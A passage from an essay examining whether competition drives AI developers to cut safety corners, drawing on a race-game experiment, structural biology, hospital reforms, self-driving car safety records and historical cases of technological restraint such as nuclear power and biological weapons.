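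Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, also gives less certain results. The coefficient is only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) for the rival's last move and −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) for position. So part of the main result comes from some pairs being less careful than others throughout. The researchers matched players at random, so these differences could come from players influencing each other early in the race or from chance.

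To explain such behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population whose members each follow one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start Unsafe and then copy. Members tend to adopt strategies that earn more, and sometimes switch at random. At a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60%, starting Unsafe and then copying does best, and at 90%, starting Safe and then copying. The result at 90% is encouraging, since two players who start Safe and copy each other never take a risk. But the researchers chose these strategies after seeing the data, and in the version that fits best, higher earnings have little effect on which strategy a member adopts. A member who sees another earning 50 points more adopts that strategy only 62% of the time. None of the four strategies depends on who is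 ahead, so the model can't be used to study how players respond to falling behind.

### From players to developers

Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary the competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how often they would have chosen Unsafe without a race. Other experiments come closer to answering this. Fernández Domingos and Han cite contests in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, although the results depended on the details. Tiokhin and Derex tested the effect of competition directly in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019) and found that people who had to compete gathered less information before committing to an answer.

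The risk in the AI race game also fell on the player who took it. If premise 3 is right and most of the harm from dangerous AI falls on others, a selfish developer has less reason to be careful than these players had. But developers also have to think about regulators and their reputation, which the game left out. The players were individuals with two minutes for each decision and a bonus of at most £5 at stake, while a company has far more to lose, more time to think, and employees who may object.

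People in a race respond to each other's moves, and this is the result most likely to apply to developers. It fits the economic models in which firms can see and respond to what their rivals do. Players became more careful after a rival had played Safe, so the result gives as much reason to hope for pacing as to fear a race.

### Rushed proteins

The evidence from structural biology is stronger, because the scientists who race have their own careers at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who use X-rays to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Spending more time on a project produces a better structure but also gives rivals more time to publish first.

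Hill and Stein begin with a model of this choice. A scientist who spends time *m* on a project expects a payoff of

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × (expected share of the credit)

where *r* is the discount rate, *P* is the project's potential and *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which rises with time. The expected share of the credit falls with time if a rival might finish first. Potential multiplies the whole payoff, so by itself it doesn't change the best amount of time to spend. A scientist working alone would take just as long over a famous protein as over an obscure one. But the famous protein attracts rivals, and the rivals make everyone hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the most important proteins.

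Hill and Stein estimated which proteins would attract rivals by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure in the three years after publication. They used only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in how highly cited the structures were, but this was enough to separate promising projects from less promising ones.

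The other measures come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where scientists deposit their structures. Hill and Stein measure speed by the time between the archive's recorded dates for when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the protein crystals, which can be the longest step. For quality, they combine three measures: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed structure fits data that the team had set aside, and how many of its bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a scientist can't make a rushed structure look better than it is.

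Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a close race with another team, against a base of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

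Promising proteins may be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty. This shrank the gap in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists were drawn to promising proteins. The quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

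A further check uses scientists who had less reason to race. Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for the other scientists, who mostly worked at universities or companies. Quality fell less on promising proteins in the structural genomics groups than elsewhere, but it should have fallen equally if those proteins were just harder. These groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the other scientists spent less time on them.

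The comparison isn't perfect, because the structural genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less famous proteins. The quality of their structures also declined somewhat as potential rose, so racing probably explains only part of the 0.7. Haste also doesn't always ruin quality. On average, these groups finished more than a year sooner than the others and still produced better structures, partly because their proteins were simpler and they rarely waited to write a paper.

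Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the view that competition causes people to cut corners, although people may not do what they say in a survey.

The scientists hurried even though the loss from coming second was moderate. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though the winners received more attention. Premise 4 may therefore not need a winner-take-all market, since a moderate loss from coming second can be enough to make people less careful.

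Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, but nobody died from the mistakes. An AI developer that expects no second chance has a stronger reason to be careful than the biologists had, but the same haste would do far more damage.

### When competition improves quality

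Competition can also save lives, as it did in English hospitals. In 2006 the government began to promote competition for patients among hospitals, which were paid fixed prices for treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates and costs changed where patients had several hospitals to choose from and where they had few. Patients became less likely to die where they had more choice, and their treatment cost no more. Hospitals couldn't attract patients by charging less, so they had a reason to offer better care.

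An earlier reform had the opposite effect. In the 1990s, hospitals in the same health service competed for contracts whose prices they could negotiate. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates among heart attack patients. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited, but not how many died because of poor care.

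The two reforms suggest that competition improves what buyers can see and compare, sometimes at the expense of what they can't. Customers of AI companies notice when a model is slow, makes mistakes or leaks their data, so competition may well make developers more careful about those things. But customers can't easily tell how long a developer spent checking whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

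### How long AI developers test their models

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures whether AI developers spend less time or effort on safety testing when their rivals release new models. The available evidence is mostly journalism. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate the later model o3. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

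This fits the claim that competition makes developers cut corners, but the comparison covers only two models from one company, and much besides competition changed between them. For example, OpenAI could have replaced some slow work with automated tests, although the people who spoke to the newspaper described the testing as less thorough.

Developers' written safety rules are easier to track than their testing. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of these rules. In one case, the earlier version barred the developer from releasing a model if its evaluations showed a high risk. The later version allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The developer may have relaxed the rule because of competition, or because it learned that its safeguards work. The wording doesn't show which explanation is right or how much testing anyone did.

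A proper study would need data on when each developer's testers received a model, how many hours they spent on it and when rivals released theirs. Unexpected releases would be the most useful. If developers cut testing short on models they were already evaluating when a rival surprised them, but not on other models, competition would be the likely cause.

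## Self-driving cars: a commercial race with visible accidents

Companies have competed to build self-driving cars since about 2010, and in the United States they have to report their crashes to the federal government. Their record tests premises 3 to 5 (that most of the harm falls on others, that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't, and that no rule or liability changes this) in an industry where people can see the harm and trace it to a company. The companies were racing. *What's Taking So Long for Driverless Cars to Go Mainstream?* (Chopra, 2017) described a "global arms race for technology and talent" over a market reportedly worth $7 trillion.

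### Google's trial of driver assistance

In 2012 Google let employees from outside its self-driving project commute in cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees were supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Cameras in the cars showed them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. The better the system drove, the less reason they had to pay attention, and someone who is asleep can't take over in a second or two. Google dropped the product and decided to build a car that would never need a person to take over.

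Google was holding back a product it might soon have sold so that it could build a more capable one. It could wait because advertising paid for the project.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in the Phoenix area. Of three fatal accidents that the roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses, only this one killed somebody outside the car. Investigators found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been watching a show on her phone. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

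In August 2023 California allowed General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Google's project, by then called Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. That October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

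### Waymo's position in late 2026

Waymo expanded more slowly at first. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, more than a decade after Google started the project. By September 2026 it had over 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*) and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

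The best independent figures on Waymo's safety come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

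Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo calculates the human benchmark itself, and Clubic points out that the figures cover only city streets. Critics quoted by Infobae add that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. That is a fair objection to claims about Waymo's software, but pedestrians benefit from fewer crashes whether the software or the braking prevents them.

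The missing freeway miles matter because Waymo had trouble on freeways in 2026. In May it paused all freeway rides to improve its software around construction zones and flooded roads, although it needed freeways and airports to expand (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). It resumed the rides at the end of July. In November California barred Waymo from freeways, and the company stopped using them in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Later that month it recalled 4,488 cars after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it still had no final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). Waymo had already issued one recall before the July restart because its cars drove into closed construction zones, so it may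 have returned to freeways too early.

### Tesla's different path

Tesla sold the kind of system Google had given up, one that steers and brakes but needs the driver to supervise it. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes the first known death, in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing its lane. By early 2020, all but one of the industry's high-profile fatal crashes had involved Autopilot, according to Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three that became public in November 2026, in which drivers had reportedly engaged Autopilot or its more advanced successor, Full Self-Driving.

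Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports that the cars had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, even though each carried a safety monitor. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, but Tesla's nine include minor collisions that nobody would report to the police. The figures that California's regulator collects on Waymo are a better comparison because they count any contact, however slight. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) summarises them.

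| Cars and period | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, four cities, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 4.1 |
| Waymo, same cities and years | Reportable to police | 1.3 |
| Waymo, California, April–June 2026 | Any contact | about 10 |
| Waymo, California, July–September 2026 | Any contact | 6 |
| Tesla, Austin, July–November 2025 | Includes minor contact | about 18 |

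Tesla's early rate was therefore two or three times Waymo's recent one, though nine crashes in one city are too few for a precise ratio. The Cybercab, a Tesla built as a robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at walking pace or slightly faster, and the two with injuries happened in tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

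Tesla's more aggressive approach has not put it ahead in robotaxis. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025, but by then it offered rides without a driver at the wheel only in Austin.

### When the limited system is more dangerous

Premise 2 is that the more profitable systems are more dangerous, and Google's trial is a counterexample to any simple version of it. The driver-assistance system was less capable than a driverless car, but in one respect it was more dangerous. It drove well enough that people stopped watching, but it still needed their supervision. Uber's operator, whose job was to watch, also stopped watching.

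It is hard to say how much more dangerous supervised cars were than driverless ones. Google observed inattentive drivers, not crashes. Deaths involving Autopilot can't be compared directly with deaths involving robotaxis, because far more people drive Teslas than ride in robotaxis. Tesla says drivers using Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than other drivers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of Tesla, replies that crashes in federal reports are rising faster than miles driven. A good test would compare supervised and driverless cars on the same roads.

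Greater capability didn't make cars safe by itself, either. Putting Google's 2012 software on the road with nobody at the wheel would presumably have been much more dangerous than testing it with a few employees who napped. The danger fell only after years of testing, so a company that rushed from assistance to full autonomy could have made its cars more dangerous before they became safer.

Driving is also an unusual product because avoiding crashes is a large part of driving well. A company that improves its software to win passengers also makes the car safer. An AI agent that gets better at chemistry or hacking doesn't become safer in the same way. Self-driving cars therefore show that premise 2 can fail, but they are weak evidence that it fails for frontier models.

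Google's lesson about supervision probably applies beyond cars. If people stop watching a car that could kill them, they may well stop reading the hundreds of routine steps a coding agent asks them to approve. A developer that has a person approve each step may be giving up speed for a check that becomes less effective as the agent improves.

### Did the safest company win?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that races to the bottom on safety are real but depend on the sector. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all ran such races, because other people bore most of the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulation forced companies to bear that cost. In self-driving cars, Narayanan and Kapoor write, market success has been "strongly correlated with safety".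 Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and came out ahead, whereas Cruise and Uber were less careful and dropped out. They think safety was part of the cause, and that the threat of losing a licence discouraged companies from taking risks.

This comparison covers only four companies, and Waymo had other advantages. It started early, and its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for years of losses. A company with better software will have fewer crashes and more customers even if it is no more cautious than its rivals. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the fatal crash and gave it up during the pandemic, when it badly needed to cut costs. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 without a comparable accident.

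Cruise is the clearest example in support of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It had to stop its driverless rides almost at once when it lost its permits, while Waymo carried on in the same city. General Motors later complained of growing competition. Its main competitor was Waymo, which had kept its permit.

Tesla is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Over the past decade, people have died in cars using its driver-assistance system, which it still sells. Drivers are supposed to supervise the system and take much of the blame for a crash, so Tesla avoids some of the consequences a robotaxi company would face. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt the company.

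Waymo's freeway pause is a more direct, though small, test of premise 4. Waymo's rides in California fell 13%, from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April 2026 to about 288,000 in July and August. They rose to a record 357,000 in September, once the cars were back on freeways. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the drop. If so, Waymo lost some business for a few months by pausing, but its customers came back. However, Waymo had no driverless rival of similar size in California to take them. A frontier developer that paused might lose its customers to several close competitors on the same day.

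The history is moderate evidence against premise 4 in this industry. It shows that a cautious company can win, especially if it is rich and has a head start, but not that caution would have saved a company that was already behind.

### When markets reward safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why companies in most industries make their products reasonably safe. Customers who know how safe a product is can refuse to buy it or pay less for it. Liability makes a company pay when it hurts someone, even someone who isn't a customer. Regulation can set a minimum standard and require companies to tell customers what they wouldn't otherwise find out. In an ideal market where everyone knows the expected harm, a company would spend the right amount on safety. Where these incentives are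 weak, Askell and colleagues expect a race to the bottom. Like Carlsmith, they think the incentives probably prevent one among drug companies.

Robotaxi passengers were poorly informed. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that Tesla had regulators black out parts of its crash reports until 2026. In any case, the worst-hit victims, the woman Uber's car killed and the pedestrian in San Francisco, were not customers.

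Regulators gave companies more reason to be safe than customers did. They could see when a crash happened and whose car was involved, and they could revoke the company's permit. Without such a penalty, making quality visible may not be enough to prevent rushed work. In Hill and Stein's study, structural biologists hurried even though a public archive recorded the quality of their work.

California's permits also work as a common rule within the state, because every robotaxi company needs them. California used its power over permits against Cruise in 2023 and against the market leader in 2026. This is strong evidence against premise 5 for robotaxis. Companies can still start where the rules are looser, as Tesla did in Texas. In the San Francisco area, California's rules made Tesla keep human drivers. But a robotaxi company that avoids California gives up the passengers there, whereas a company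 that offers an AI model over the internet can often move and keep the same customers. Askell and colleagues worry that countries might therefore use weak rules to compete for AI companies.

### Why catastrophic AI is different

The incentives that worked on robotaxi companies depend on accidents being small. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies crashes of autonomous cars as local harms, which affect particular people or places. After a crash, engineers can correct the software, officials can tighten the rules, and the public can decide whom to trust. If an accident permanently ended human control over the future, nobody would be able to do these things.

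Liability also works less well when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. If a company worth $100 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, it would take at most a tenth of the harm into account, because it could lose no more than it had even if a court awarded full damages. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a company might be so powerful that its collapse could also destroy civilisation, which would make its bankruptcy little comfort. They regard that much concentration of power as the bigger problem and consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

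Rare harms are also difficult to measure in advance. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because minor crashes are common. Even after 271 million miles, Waymo didn't have enough data to report on fatal crashes separately. At the usual American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over that distance. If a catastrophe can happen only once, no one can measure its rate beforehand, and a reckless developer would have the same clean record as a careful one until the catastrophe happened.

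Some failures of robotaxis already affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its remote staff could answer, and cars stopped at dark intersections, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because their software might let them drive into floodwater, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Neither fault was catastrophic, but copies of an AI model share weaknesses in the same way, and there may be millions of copies.

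Other harms from AI may be hard to trace to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. Social media companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms, and researchers still dispute how much damage these algorithms do. Because no one was clearly to blame, reputation and liability had little effect on the companies, and regulators moved slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they want regulators to collect evidence early to tell which is which.

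That approach works best when harm comes from a particular use of AI, such as driving, that one authority can license. A frontier model may be used in many industries, and it could also cause harm inside the developer's laboratory before anyone has applied for a permit. The regulator would then have to act on tests and forecasts, without an accident like the one that led California to stop Cruise.

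## Valuable technologies that were given up or held back

People have left some promising technologies unused for decades. These cases are evidence against the claim that someone will always build a technology if it is profitable or powerful enough. Premise 4 (a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't) and premise 5 (no rule, liability or agreement changes this) both rely on something like that claim. But a case is good evidence only if someone could have gained by going ahead.

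### How researchers chose the cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This definition excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and trials that test vaccines by infecting volunteers. Human genetic engineering and biological weapons are on a separate list of plausible cases that they haven't investigated. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose promising ones to study, so their work can show that restraint happens, but not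 how often.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. Testing covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who could profit the biggest reason to doubt the cases as examples of temptation.

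Grace (2022) uses a looser test in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listing technologies that she guesses are valuable and that seem to have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. For example, she writes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

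The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022) includes delays that had little to do with caution. For example, Maas says electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Electric cars of the time also had a short range, so petrol cars may have won just because they were better.

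In all three collections, a technology that people abandoned because it didn't pay can look like a case of restraint. For example, Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost, but if cost alone would have ended the project, the fear of crashes made no difference. Maas also describes a bias in the other direction, in which people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they only planned, or assume those would never have worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger. One useful check is to look for a place where people didn't share the worry about a technology. If they went ahead there and profited, the worry probably made a difference elsewhere.

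### Human cloning and edited embryos

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that over the next five years WIRED magazine routinely argued that human cloning was the future and that people should get used to it. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents wanted clones, and a few fertility doctors promised to make them. Many countries banned the practice, and most of the medical profession condemned it. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has proved that a cloned baby exists. A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one but never provided evidence.

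The temptation to clone humans was probably small. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, so a clinic using the same method would have put many women and babies at risk. Most infertile couples could have a child in other ways. The bans may have mattered, but human cloning might have remained very rare without them.

Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, could be worth much more. Grace considers human genetic manipulation a notable example of restraint, because countries have barely pursued it even though it could make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. But a country would have to wait decades for edited children to grow up, and the clinic would receive little of the gain. For inherited diseases, clinics can usually test a couple's embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing adds little.

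The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the restraint on creating gene-edited babies in 2018, about six years after researchers developed CRISPR, which made gene editing cheap. He announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment.

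Several foreign scientists had known about He's plans, but the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. The rules didn't stop him, but his punishment may have deterred others. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how the United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to. Local protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and similar protests gave rise to national organisations. They never won a national ban, even after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its safety rules increasingly strict, sometimes changing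 them while a plant was under construction.

Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost 9 times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. After 1978, the next reactors that companies started and eventually finished were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, begun in 2013. Heninger isn't sure whether activists deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power or the commission just had no incentive to get plants built.

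He also estimates what the country gave up. Nuclear electricity costs about $150 per megawatt-hour in the United States, and construction accounts for about 80% of that. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. With Korean construction costs, the American price would fall to about $60, which Heninger takes to be $20 less than coal and about the same as natural gas. A fifth of US electricity is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Producing that much with nuclear power instead would have the following benefits each year:

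| Fuel replaced | Direct saving | Climate damage avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Natural gas | Close to zero | $20 billion | 2,000 |

Power companies are paid for electricity, but usually not for cleaner air or a cooler climate. When gas is cheap, they gain almost nothing by choosing nuclear reactors, so forgoing them takes little restraint. The incentive to build reactors was stronger before gas became cheap, but high interest rates and slower growth in demand also discouraged construction in the 1970s and 1980s.

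France is the best evidence that American rules and protests mattered. Its government chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply 70% of its electricity. Construction costs rose in France too, but much more gradually. Korzekwa adds that the American slowdown partly sustained itself, because costs usually fall as builders gain experience, and American companies built too few reactors to gain much.

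It is harder to tell how much any one rule contributed. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 2010 study in which the commission's staff estimated that the rules on documenting every weld and cable add 15–25% to construction costs. That is a large burden, but far less than a ninefold increase.

The restraint is now weakening because wealthy companies want the electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) counts technology firms, which want power for their data centres, among the major backers of new American reactors. A May 2025 executive order also told the commission to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton point out in *New Nuclear Responsibility* that earlier revivals ended in delays and cost overruns. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*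 cites an estimate that the next reactor of the type used at Vogtle could cost at least 25% less. If companies build many reactors under rules much like the old ones, that would suggest reactors had mainly lacked a buyer willing to pay.

### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed it, then violated it for most of two decades by secretly expanding its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

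Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as laboratories that make weapons, and the convention has no inspectors. Even a leak that killed dozens of people didn't settle whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. Korzekwa cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

The American response is more encouraging. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but didn't restart its own biological weapons programme. So, contrary to premise 4, a rival's cheating didn't force it to race. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons, which deterred an attack more reliably than germs that might drift with the wind or infect its own troops. Grace suspects that biological weapons may not be very useful. If so, the United States lost little by giving them up, although Soviet leaders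 evidently thought they were worth a great deal of money and risk.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

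Some biologists wanted to build a mirror bacterium to learn how life works. Mirror bacteria might also be a cheap way to make mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. But in December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They asked funders not to support the work. They expected building a mirror bacterium to take at least a decade, and they didn't object to making individual mirror molecules.

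As far as is publicly known, nobody had built a mirror bacterium by 2026, and no treaty specifically banned them. Restraint depended mainly on scientists' promises and funders' decisions. Researchers disagreed about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help make drugs but would be a big step towards a complete mirror cell.

These scientists acted early, persuaded by an argument rather than an accident, and some gave up their own projects. But two years is a short time to test their restraint, especially since nobody could have built the organism in that time anyway. A scientific taboo can also end quickly. Korzekwa writes that climate scientists avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected among them, published a paper on it in 2006. Within about two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

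### How the gains compare with those from AI

None of these technologies offered a private company a gain as large and as quick as the one that frontier developers expect.

| Technology | Likely gain | When it would come | Who would receive it | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Within a year or two | Parents and clinics | Only if someone talked |
| Germline editing | Small for disease, perhaps large for other traits | After decades for other traits | Mostly the children and their countries | Only if someone talked |
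| US nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year | After years of construction | Mostly the public | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful military value | After years of development | Governments | Rarely |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | After a decade or more | Researchers and drug companies | Perhaps, through funding and publications |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Within months of a release | Developers and their customers | Partly, through chips and data centres |

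Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier for companies to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas thinks AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past, such as strong public aversion, a single institution in control, and a long development path with no profitable products along the way. Mirror bacteria have roughly such a path, although mirror molecules may have some commercial value. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model and use the money to build the next one.

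Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a related objection, which *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) quotes and disputes. Mechanize argues that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric power did the same job for nearly the same price. It says nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Mechanize thinks AI is more like the weapons.

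Drago replies that this theory can't be proved wrong, because its supporters can dismiss any abandoned technology as not important enough. He also argues that people can create substitutes. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and he thinks they could do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

The first reply is fair unless Mechanize specifies in advance how large an advantage has to be. Mechanize's own example, nuclear weapons, is also weaker than it looks, because by Maas's count governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. However, some of those countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and so had a substitute, and the countries that kept their weapons still have enough to cause a catastrophe.

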